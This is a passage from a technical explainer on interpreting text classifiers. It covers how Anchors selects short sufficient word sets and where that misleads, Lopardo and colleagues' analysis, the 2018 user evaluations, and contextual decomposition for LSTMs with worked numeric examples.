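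Ribeiro and colleagues set the beam width *B* = 10, the tolerance ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. They left the effect of these settings to future work. The tolerance seems large for a threshold of 0.95, because a candidate with a precision of 0.91 can count as equal to one with a precision of 1. A beam of ten will usually keep both. With a beam of one, the search might keep the less precise word and then need another to reach the threshold. Seldon's software package Alibi, which includes a reimplementation of Anchors, uses a beam of one by default, which amounts to the greedy search.

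### Why the software looks for short anchors

The released code doesn't maximise coverage. In the first theoretical analysis of the method, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, describe it as solving a different problem:

$$\min_{A}\; |A| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{prec}(A) \ge 0.95$$

Here |*A*| is the number of words in the anchor. The Anchors paper minimizes length instead of directly maximizing coverage because coverage can be expensive to compute, and there is often no collection of texts on which to compute it. Short anchors also tend to have higher coverage, because fewer words have to be present. The 2016 workshop paper already stated the problem this way and used length as a stand-in for the reader's effort.

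How much the substitution matters depends on the definition of coverage. If the software keeps each word half the time and measures coverage on the perturbed copies, an anchor of *k* words has a coverage of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The shortest anchor then has the highest coverage, so the substitution makes no difference. Alibi measures coverage this way, so its coverage figure depends only on the anchor's length.

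Lopardo and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of real documents in a collection that contain the anchor. Knowing how often a rule will apply requires this count of real texts. A single rare word such as "exquisite" can then have lower coverage than the pair "not" and "bad", so the shortest anchor may not be the most widely useful one.

### The anchor for "Good, not bad"

For each word outside the anchor, the public software draws the number of copies of the text in which to alter that word, then picks that many copies at random. Lopardo and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each word in each copy. In the toy example, the classifier returns "positive" for "good" or for "not" together with "bad". When no word is fixed, all eight subsets of the text's words are equally likely. Five of them are positive, so the precision of the empty rule is 5/8.

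| Words always kept | Positive outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| not | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| bad | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| good | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| not, bad | 2 of 2 | 1 |

"Good" is the only single word that reaches a precision of 0.95, so it is the anchor. The pair "not, bad" is also sufficient, with a precision of 1, but the software returns the shorter set. A reader who sees only "good" learns one of the two reasons for the prediction and can't tell that there is another.

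Lopardo and colleagues proved that this happens for every rule of the same form, at any threshold, in an idealised version of the algorithm they call exhaustive Anchors. This version computes the exact precision of every possible word set, keeps the sets above the threshold and picks the shortest, breaking ties by highest precision. The real software matched the proof on four reviews that each satisfied two conditions of different lengths, returning the shorter condition in all 100 runs on each review.

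### How repetition removes a word

Suppose a classifier returns "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is "very, good", as expected. Now suppose the review contains "good" once and "very" *m* times.

If the anchor is "good" alone, the software flips a separate coin for each "very". The prediction changes only if every "very" disappears, which has a probability of 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. The precision of "good" is therefore

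$$\mathrm{prec}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}$$

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of "good" alone | Anchor at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | very, good |
| 2 | 0.75 | very, good |
| 3 | 0.875 | very, good |
| 4 | 0.9375 | very, good |
| 5 | 0.969 | good |

When the review contains a fifth "very", the explanation no longer includes the word, even though the classifier hasn't changed and still returns "negative" for any review without it. Lopardo and colleagues found the same change between four and five occurrences in 100 runs of the software, apart from some variation due to sampling.

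The cutoff depends on the threshold. At 0.99, "very" would stay in the anchor if it occurred up to six times and drop out at seven. For a classifier that needs several words, the precision is the product of 1 − 2<sup>−*m*</sup> over the needed words that the anchor leaves out. If two needed words occur five times each, leaving out both gives 0.969 × 0.969 = 0.938, so at a threshold of 0.95 one has to stay. If one of them occurs six times, the product rises to 0.954 and both drop out. The anchor keeps the needed words that occur least often in the text.

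Repeating a word can also produce an empty anchor. If "good" occurred four times in the toy text, the label would stay the same in 95.3% of perturbations with no words fixed, so the empty rule would already meet the threshold.

LIME doesn't have this problem by default because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. In long reviews, where common words often occur five times or more, an anchor may leave out a word that the classifier requires. The effect is strongest for words whose presence matters but how often they occur doesn't, as in this rule.

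### Ignored words and linear models

An explanation shouldn't contain words that have no effect on the classifier. Exhaustive Anchors never includes such words. Removing one would leave the precision unchanged and make the anchor shorter, so the original anchor couldn't have been the shortest.

The released Anchors software sometimes includes words that have no effect on the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues gave a linear classifier a coefficient of zero for the word "indie" and ran the software 100 times on one text. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They attribute this to the approximate search, but error in estimating precision may be enough to cause it. If "great" has a true precision of 0.94, so does "great, indie", and a lucky sample could lift the estimate for the pair above the 0.95 threshold.

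For linear classifiers on TF-IDF features, Lopardo and colleagues could predict which words the anchor contains. The classifier adds up the values of the words in the text, where the value of word *j* is its coefficient $\lambda_j$ times its inverse document frequency $v_j$ (the part of TF-IDF that is larger for rarer words). The prediction is positive if the total plus an intercept $\lambda_0$ is above zero. In a random perturbation, a word in the anchor always contributes its full value and any other word contributes half its value on average. With many words, the total roughly follows a bell curve, which gives

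$$\mathrm{prec}(A) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}\right)$$

where $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $a_j$ is the number of those occurrences in the anchor, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding a positive word to the anchor raises the average total (the numerator) and reduces the spread (the denominator), so the precision rises. The approximation improves as the text gets longer, and it assumes that the anchor contains at most half the text.

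The anchor therefore consists of the words with the highest values, added in order until it reaches the threshold. Words with negative values are never included. The proof assumes that the intercept is not too negative.

Suppose the values in a four-word example are 3 for "great", 2 for "good", 1 for "fine" and −4 for "slow", with an intercept of 0. The total is 2, so the prediction is positive.

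| Words always kept | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.56 |
| great | 0.75 |
| good | 0.75 |
| fine | 0.63 |
| slow | 0.25 |
| great, good | 1 |

The anchor is "great, good", because no single word is sufficient and no other pair is. "Slow" has the largest effect of any word on the total, but it can't be in the anchor because keeping it makes the label less stable. An anchor shows which words are enough to secure a prediction and leaves out even strong evidence against it.

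### Easy predictions and neural networks

Lopardo and colleagues tested their prediction for linear models on the real Anchors software. They trained a logistic regression on each of three sets of reviews (restaurants, Yelp and IMDB), with accuracies of 85% to 88%, and ran Anchors ten times on each positive review. They compared each anchor with the same number of top-valued words using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no words in common.

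| Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive reviews | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Model's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Agreement is poor across all reviews but much better for those on which the model was less confident. Lopardo and colleagues explain that when a model is confident, most of the text must be removed before the label changes, and many different short sets of words therefore pass the 0.95 threshold. Exhaustive Anchors would choose the most precise of these sets, but the software skips this step and effectively returns one at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), a shorter account of the same work, states that the official implementation isn't designed to output the best anchor.

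Trained classifiers are confident on most texts, so for most texts a second run of Anchors may return different words that are just as sufficient. This is a serious practical problem, because an anchor doesn't show that its words are more important to the model than the others.

Longer documents add to the instability. On restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, the software's anchors matched those of a full search with Jaccard indices of 0.87 to 1.00 across five types of classifier. On a Yelp sample that averages 133 words, the indices fell to between 0.68 and 0.75 for the three trained classifiers other than a decision tree. A full search isn't a practical remedy, since that experiment took more than 24 hours on the Yelp reviews.

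The result for linear models has not been proved for neural networks, but it suggests what Anchors might do there. Near a given text, a network behaves approximately like a linear model whose coefficients are its partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each word's TF-IDF score. Anchors should then pick the words with the highest derivative times inverse document frequency. Lopardo and colleagues tested this on networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, trained to about 90% accuracy on the same three datasets. The Jaccard index between the predicted words and those Anchors picked was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive reviews, and up to 0.88 on reviews the networks classified less confidently. The researchers had expected better predictions from multiplying the derivative by the word's whole TF-IDF score, which includes how often the word occurs in the text.

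Where this works, the derivatives give a faster explanation without random variation, but computing them requires access to the network's internals. The result also applies to a narrow kind of network, since all nine took word counts rescaled by TF-IDF as input and so ignored word order. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to any differentiable classifier, but a transformer responds to order and context, so a single derivative per word may describe it much less well.

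### The 2018 tests on tables of data

Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated Anchors with simulated users on three tabular datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and whether a loan will go bad. An anchor here is a set of conditions on columns, such as "never married" and "no capital gain or loss". For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression, 400 gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network.

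The simulated user received an explanation of one prediction and applied it to unseen rows. With an anchor, the user predicted the same label for every row that satisfied the rule. With LIME, it is unclear how close a new row must be for the explanation to apply, so the researchers simulated two users. One applied the linear model to every row. The other predicted only when the linear model's probability exceeded a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the test data so that this user's precision matched that of Anchors.

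| Dataset and model | Anchors, precision | LIME on every row, precision | Anchors, coverage | Tuned LIME, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
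| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision of Anchors is close to or above 95% in every row, while LIME's is between 66% and 81%. This comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage, because its weights weren't meant to apply to every row. When LIME's threshold is tuned to give the same precision as Anchors, LIME covers more rows in five of the nine cases and Anchors in four. A real user couldn't tune LIME this way, because it requires the test answers, and the best threshold varied from 67% to 91%. These results suggest that the two methods contain similar amounts of usable information, but only Anchors shows the user when to apply it.

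A single anchor has low coverage. For the rearrest network, an anchor applied to about one person in 90 on average. Using several anchors that cover different cases raises coverage. For the boosted trees, it reached around 50% with ten anchors picked to cover as many validation rows as possible.

The workshop paper had reported similar simulations with boosted trees on the income data and hospital readmissions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that those conditions favoured Anchors because the models behaved simply over most of the input. Two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data. A few rules are unlikely to cover that much of a text classifier's input, because texts can express the same opinion in many different words.

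### The study with 26 users

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used the income and rearrest data. Participants saw ten of the model's predictions, then tried to predict its output on ten new rows. They repeated this after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each participant used LIME on one dataset and Anchors on the other. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when very confident.

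The other two tasks used a model that answers questions about pictures. Each participant worked with two pictures, one with LIME and the other with Anchors, and predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing the explanations. The anchors were words in the question. In an example from the paper with a different model and a picture of a dog, the anchor for "What animal is featured in this picture?" was the single word "What". This anchor exposed a flaw in the model, which also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

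The table gives the results after participants saw one explanation. Precision is the percentage of their predictions that were correct, and coverage is the percentage of cases in which they made a prediction.

| Task | Precision: none | LIME | Anchors | Coverage: none | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Rearrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
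| Picture 1 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Picture 2 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

For the first picture, people predicted the model slightly less accurately with LIME than with no explanation, but were willing to predict nearly twice as often. With Anchors, 93% of their predictions were right. Multiplying how often people predicted by how often they were right or wrong gives rough results over all the questions about that picture. Participants predicted about 41% correctly and 30% wrongly with LIME, and about 30% correctly and 2% wrongly with Anchors. LIME therefore led to more right answers but also far more mistakes, so which is better depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than an "I don't know".

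Participants also took between a third and two thirds as long per prediction with anchors as with LIME. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

After a second explanation, the results were less one-sided. On the income data, precision was 89.9% with LIME and 87.4% with Anchors. On the rearrest data, it was 95.8% with Anchors and 72.9% with LIME, which had reached 98.1% after the first explanation. Swings this large suggest the numbers are noisy. If the users split evenly, about 13 people worked with each method on each dataset, and the Anchors figure for rearrest after one explanation comes from roughly 30 predictions.

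The simulations used tables, and the user study used tables and questions about pictures, so none of these tests involved text classification. The questions are text, but they are short, and the model's answer also depends on the picture. For sentiment, the 2018 paper has only illustrations such as "This movie is not bad". Its evidence that anchors help people predict a text classifier was therefore indirect.

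### Are anchors faithful by construction?

Ribeiro and colleagues claim that anchors are faithful "by construction", since a word set counts as an anchor only if the model's outputs confirm it. But the guarantee covers only the measured share of labels that stay the same under one kind of perturbation of one text.

Changing the perturbations can change the anchor. In Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a tutorial for Alibi, the anchor for a film review has more words when the software replaces words with similar ones than when it replaces them with placeholders. Each anchor meets the 95% threshold on the perturbations used to find it, so meeting the threshold doesn't show which one describes the model better.

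The gap between perturbations and real texts is also wider for text than for tables. Tabular Anchors fills in the columns outside the rule from real rows of validation data, so its perturbations are close to the rows that users will meet. Even so, precision on test data was slightly below 95% in two of the nine cases. Text perturbations all come from one sentence, so the result is weak evidence about a sentence that contains the same words but has a different structure.

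The 2018 paper's opening example gives two anchors for the same LSTM, "not, bad" for "positive" and "not, good" for "negative". Both apply to "Good, not bad", so one of them must be wrong there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors can conflict, but consider it unlikely because anchors have high precision. If it happens, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily help here, because the perturbations of "This movie is not bad" may never include a sentence like "Good, not bad".

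An implementation can also weaken the guarantee. The 2018 algorithm accepts a rule only if the lower bound on its precision is above 0.95. Seldon's Alibi accepts a rule if its measured precision reaches 0.95 and the lower bound exceeds 0.90. If no rule within the allowed length qualifies, Alibi returns the best of the rejected rules and logs a warning. A user who looks only at the highlighted words could miss that warning.

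Even when its sufficiency guarantee is correct, an anchor can omit a word the model used. The classifier that needs both "very" and "good" always relies on "very", yet the anchor drops that word once it occurs five times. The remaining anchor, "good", correctly indicates how often the label stays the same, but it doesn't fully describe what the classifier checks. The claim that anchors are faithful therefore holds if "faithful" means that the prediction persists under the chosen changes, but not if it means that the anchor lists what the model used.

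Anchors for predictions near the decision boundary can be long and apply to few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man in the income data whose probability of earning more than $50,000 was 0.57 according to the model. Almost any change to his details reversed the prediction, so his anchor has conditions on nine of the twelve attributes, including his country, age range, race, marital status and occupation. The anchor is precise, but it covers few other people and shows little except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME may be the better choice here because its weights show which attributes pushed the prediction in each direction, although readers may still apply those weights to cases they don't fit.

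Text classifiers show the same pattern. Lopardo and colleagues lowered the intercept of a linear classifier step by step, which moved the same review closer to the decision boundary. The anchors grew longer, adding the words with the next-highest values. A confident prediction has many short anchors, and the software picks among them almost at random. An anchor is most informative between these two cases, when the prediction depends on a few words and no other small set would be sufficient.

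## Phrase contributions computed inside the network: contextual decomposition

LIME and Anchors explanations depend on how the software alters the text. Contextual decomposition avoids this by following the network's computation on the original text and dividing each intermediate result between a chosen phrase and everything else. The phrase's attribution score for a label is its part of the label's raw score after the network has read the last word.

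Murdoch and colleagues designed the method for LSTMs, which were a standard choice for text in 2018, and its equations follow the LSTM's equations line by line.

### How an LSTM updates its memory

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word. The cell state $c_t$ is its long-term memory. The hidden state $h_t$ is what it passes to the next step and, after the last word, to the final layer that scores the labels. When word *t* arrives as a vector $x_t$, the network first computes four vectors:

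$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

Each line adds up a term for the current word, a term for the hidden state left by the earlier words, and a bias *b*, which is a constant that doesn't depend on the text. The sigmoid function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The network then updates its two states:

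$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate content $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass on. If an entry of the old memory is 0.6, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.8 and the candidate is 0.5, the new entry is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.94.

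Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) write in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that gates are supposed to regulate the flow of information and carry no content of their own. But one word also changes the effect of another through the gates. In "not bad", the word "not" alters the hidden state, which then helps to set the gates when "bad" arrives. Murdoch and colleagues built their method on this observation. Each word's contribution to a sum can be read off separately, but a product of two numbers that depend on different words doesn't belong to either word alone, so the method needs a rule for assigning it.

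### The inside part and the outside part

The user chooses a phrase, which is an unbroken run of words. The method then writes both states as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The inside part, β, holds the contributions that come only from the phrase, while the outside part, γ, holds everything that involves other words, even partly. All four vectors start at zero, and the method updates them word by word alongside the LSTM.

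Substituting the divided hidden state into the input gate puts four terms inside the sigmoid:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i \beta_{t-1} + V_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i)$$

The terms come from the current word, the phrase so far, the rest of the earlier text and the bias. To trace their effects separately, the method has to replace the sigmoid of a sum with a sum of four shares:

$$i_t = i^{\text{word}}_t + i^{\text{phrase}}_t + i^{\text{rest}}_t + i^{\text{bias}}_t$$

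Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearizing and write each share as a function *L* of its term, so the current word's share is $L_\sigma(W_i x_t)$. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, find the name confusing because the functions *L* are still non-linear. The notation also doesn't show that each share depends on all four terms.

### Splitting a tanh

Suppose a tanh receives the sum of two inputs, 1 and −2. Its output is tanh(−1) = −0.76. Taking the tanh of each input separately gives 0.76 and −0.96, which add up to −0.20, so these can't be the inputs' shares of the output.

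Another approach is to add the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. These changes always add up to the total change in the output, but the change recorded for each input depends on the order in which they are added.

| Order | Share of 1 | Share of −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then −2 | 0.76 | −1.52 | −0.76 |
| −2, then 1 | 0.20 | −0.96 | −0.76 |
| Average | 0.48 | −1.24 | −0.76 |

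The terms inside a gate have no natural order, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all the orders. For two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(\bigl[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \bigl[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Four terms have 24 orders to average, which still takes little computation. A share can fall outside the function's range, as −1.24 does here. The calculation also evaluates the function on incomplete sums, so it uses values such as tanh(1) that the network never computed for this text.

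This averaging is the rule behind Shapley values, which come from game theory. The rule divides the payoff of a joint effort by giving each participant the average amount they add over all possible orders of joining. Here the participants are the terms, and the payoff is the tanh of their sum. Jumelet and colleagues point out that the shares are the Shapley values of the individual function. SHAP applies the rule to words and the output of the whole classifier, which requires many runs on partial texts. Contextual decomposition applies it inside each gate and then multiplies the results, so its phrase scores are not the Shapley values of the phrases. In *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) call the decomposition an approximation because the words interact in non-linear ways.

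Murdoch and colleagues average only over the 6 of the 24 orders in which the bias comes first, because this gave better results. If the 1 in the example were a bias, its share would change from 0.48 to 0.76, and the share of the −2 would change from −1.24 to −1.52. Jumelet and colleagues object that fixing the bias in first position gives it a larger share, since that share no longer depends on the size of the other terms, so they average over all the orders. Their own conclusions held under both rules, although the numbers changed.

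The sigmoid's value at zero is 0.5, so the changes from adding the terms one by one add up to the gate's value minus 0.5. Some share has to include the remaining 0.5. If the bias comes first, its share can be σ(*b*), which includes the 0.5 and makes the bias's share larger still.

### Multiplying out the gates

Once each gate is a sum of shares, the products in the memory update become sums of smaller products, called cross-terms. The method assigns each cross-term to the inside or the outside part. The forget gate has the same four shares as the input gate. For the old memory, when the current word belongs to the phrase, the assignment is

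$$\beta^f_t = \bigl(f^{\text{word}}_t + f^{\text{phrase}}_t + f^{\text{bias}}_t\bigr) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$
$$\gamma^f_t = f^{\text{rest}}_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}$$

The portion of the phrase's old memory that the network keeps because of the phrase itself or the bias stays in the inside part, and the portion it keeps because of other words moves to the outside part. The memory of other words always stays outside, even when the phrase caused the network to keep or erase it.

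Suppose the network is reading "The film is not bad", has reached "bad", and the phrase is "not bad". The numbers below are invented and describe a single entry of each vector. The old memory is 0.6, of which 0.4 is inside (from "not") and 0.2 is outside. The forget gate is 0.9, of which 0.2 comes from "bad", 0.1 from "not", 0.1 from the other words and 0.5 from the bias. The inside part of the kept memory is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.32. The outside part is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22.

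The new content is the product of the input gate and the candidate. Each has four shares, so the product has 16 cross-terms. The table's rows are the input gate's shares, which sum to 0.8, and its columns are the candidate's shares, which sum to 0.5.

| | "bad": 0.5 | "not": −0.2 | Other words: 0.1 | Bias: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad": 0.3 | 0.15, inside | −0.06, inside | 0.03, outside | 0.03, inside |
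| "not": 0.1 | 0.05, inside | −0.02, inside | 0.01, outside | 0.01, inside |
| Other words: 0.2 | 0.10, outside | −0.04, outside | 0.02, outside | 0.02, outside |
| Bias: 0.2 | 0.10, inside | −0.04, inside | 0.02, outside | 0.02, outside |

The inside terms add up to 0.22 and the outside terms to 0.18, which together make 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

The table also shows that a bias multiplied by a term from the phrase counts as inside, and a bias multiplied by a term from other words counts as outside. The product of the two biases depends on no word, and Murdoch and colleagues put it outside. So the outside part isn't exactly zero even when the phrase is the whole text. Jumelet and colleagues later used such bias terms to look for a model's defaults.

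This scheme has 24 cross-terms, counting those that involve the old memory, and assigns 11 of them to the inside part. Jumelet and colleagues count 15 and assign 5 to the inside part, because they add the current word to the inside or outside part before splitting the gates. The assignment is otherwise the same.

When the current word isn't in the phrase, every cross-term involving that word counts toward the outside part. If the phrase were "not" alone, the inside part of the kept memory would be (0.1 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.24, and the inside part of the new content would be −0.02 + 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.05. The phrase's part of the memory would be 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19, compared with 0.32 + 0.22 = 0.54 for "not bad".

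### From the inside part to a score

The last step of each update turns the memory into the hidden state. The method splits tanh($c_t$) into two shares with the two-term formula and multiplies both by the whole output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t) \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

For "not bad", the inside and outside parts of the memory are 0.54 and 0.40, and their shares of tanh(0.94) = 0.735 are 0.424 and 0.311. Multiplying these shares by an output gate of 0.8 gives β = 0.339 and γ = 0.249.

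Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate whole because they found that splitting it like the other gates didn't improve their results. The gate depends on the whole text, so words outside the phrase can still affect β.

The final layer multiplies the last hidden state by a weight matrix *W* to get the raw scores, so the probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W\beta_T + W\gamma_T)$$

where *T* is the position of the last word. The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, one number for each label. If "bad" is the last word and the weight for "positive" is 2, the phrase "not bad" contributes 0.68 to the raw score of 1.18, and everything else contributes 0.50.

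Murdoch and colleagues suggest reading a phrase's score like a logistic regression coefficient, because both add to a label's raw score. With two labels, they usually subtract the phrase's score for one label from its score for the other. A difference of 2 in favour of "positive" multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 7.4, if the outside part stays the same.

The inside and outside scores add up to the network's raw score. Saphra and Lopez measured an average discrepancy of less than 0.001%. This confirms the arithmetic, but any way of dividing the cross-terms would pass the same check. Saphra and Lopez say the check doesn't detect errors in how the method allocates credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words.

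### The interaction in "not bad"

Unlike LIME's separate word weights, phrase scores can show how "not" reverses "bad". The interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{score(not bad)} - \text{score(not)} - \text{score(bad)}$$

In the worked example, the inside part of the memory is 0.54 for "not bad", 0.19 for "not" and about 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.28 for "bad". The figure for "bad" assumes that regrouping the terms leaves the shares unchanged, though in practice it shifts them a little. The interaction is 0.54 − 0.19 − 0.28 = 0.07, which is the sum of the cross-terms that mix the two words: 0.08 from "bad" preserving the memory of "not", plus 0.05 and −0.06 from the new content. These terms count as inside only when the scored phrase contains both words, and otherwise as outside.

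The interaction within a longer phrase depends on how the user divides it. In "not very good", subtracting the scores of "not" and "very good" from the score of the whole phrase gives the effect of the negation. If the user subtracts the scores of the three single words instead, the result also includes the effect of "very" on "good".

Saphra and Lopez apply the same subtraction to the hidden-state vectors and divide the length of the result by the length of the vector for both words together. They computed this measure for pairs of words in English sentences, using an LSTM trained to predict the next word. Words with a close grammatical relationship generally interacted more than words with a distant one, even when the same number of words separated them. The measure therefore seems to reflect how the network combines words, although it is the quantity most vulnerable to the allocation errors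 they describe.

### Word scores in the 2018 experiments

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on two sentiment tasks. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of film reviews of 2 to 52 words, with a human label for each review and for the phrases within it. Their LSTM classified 87.2% of these reviews correctly. The other dataset was Yelp reviews, of which the LSTM classified 95.4% correctly. To save computing time, they explained predictions only for a random subset of the Yelp reviews with at most 40 words.

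They compared contextual decomposition with four other methods:

- Gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with a word's vector and multiplies this by the vector.
- Leave one out, which replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in the log probability.
- Cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam that also divides an LSTM's output among the words.
- Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

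Integrated gradients needed considerable tuning. Murdoch and colleagues consulted its creators, used a row of full stops as the blank input and rescaled the scores of each review. They excluded the roughly 6% of Yelp reviews that still gave unusable numbers.

The first experiment compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same task. The table gives the correlations.

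| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Contextual decomposition has the highest correlation on SST, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients, but cell decomposition does better on Yelp. These results serve only as a basic check before the phrase experiments, which is how Murdoch and colleagues present them.

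Logistic regression coefficients are also a doubtful standard. A word has the same coefficient in every text, whereas people use an LSTM because it takes context into account. The LSTM was four percentage points more accurate than the logistic regression on SST, so it must have computed something different on some reviews. An accurate explanation of the LSTM should therefore not correlate perfectly with the coefficients. Arras, Osman and colleagues reject the test as inadequate for this reason in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019).

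### Phrases that go against the prediction

Murdoch and colleagues' main claim is about phrases. The Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" on its own is strongly positive, with a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. A similar pattern appeared in "not worth the time".

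Murdoch and colleagues then used a logistic regression on short phrases to search the Yelp data for more cases like this. They collected strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contained a strong phrase of the opposite sentiment. The score distributions of the positive and negative inner phrases were clearly separate with contextual decomposition but nearly identical with the other methods.

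A larger test used the human labels in SST. Murdoch and colleagues selected reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the review. One such review begins by calling the actress Robin Tunney easy to love, then complains that her choices become harder and harder to understand. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. The statistic is 0 for no separation and 1 for complete separation. For methods that score only words, such as integrated gradients, they summed the scores of a phrase's words to get the phrase's score.

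| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.61 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |

A value of 0.74 means that the share of negative phrases scoring below some cutoff is 74 percentage points higher than the share of positive phrases scoring below it. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. The two tests measure different things, since gradient had the lowest correlations in the word test but comes second here, and cell decomposition was best on the Yelp words but comes last here.

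Contextual decomposition has an advantage in these tests because it puts every product of the phrase with other words in the outside part. Its score for "favorite" is therefore close to what the word would contribute alone, which is also what a logistic regression coefficient or a human label for an isolated phrase describes. Leave one out measures the word's effect in this text. Removing "favorite" leaves "used to be my", which is hardly negative, so the word may have made the LSTM's prediction more negative, in which case a negative score is correct. Arras and colleagues similarly object that the phrase labels ignore the rest of the sentence. The 0.74 is good evidence that contextual decomposition can recover the sentiment of a phrase from within a text of the opposite sentiment, but weaker evidence that the score describes the phrase's role in the prediction.

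### Negation

Murdoch and colleagues also tested the interaction score. They searched the SST training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation, such as "not", "never" or "lacks", followed by a positive or negative expression. They classed each phrase as a positive or negative negation according to its human label, so "isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one. For each phrase, they subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated expression from the score of the whole phrase.

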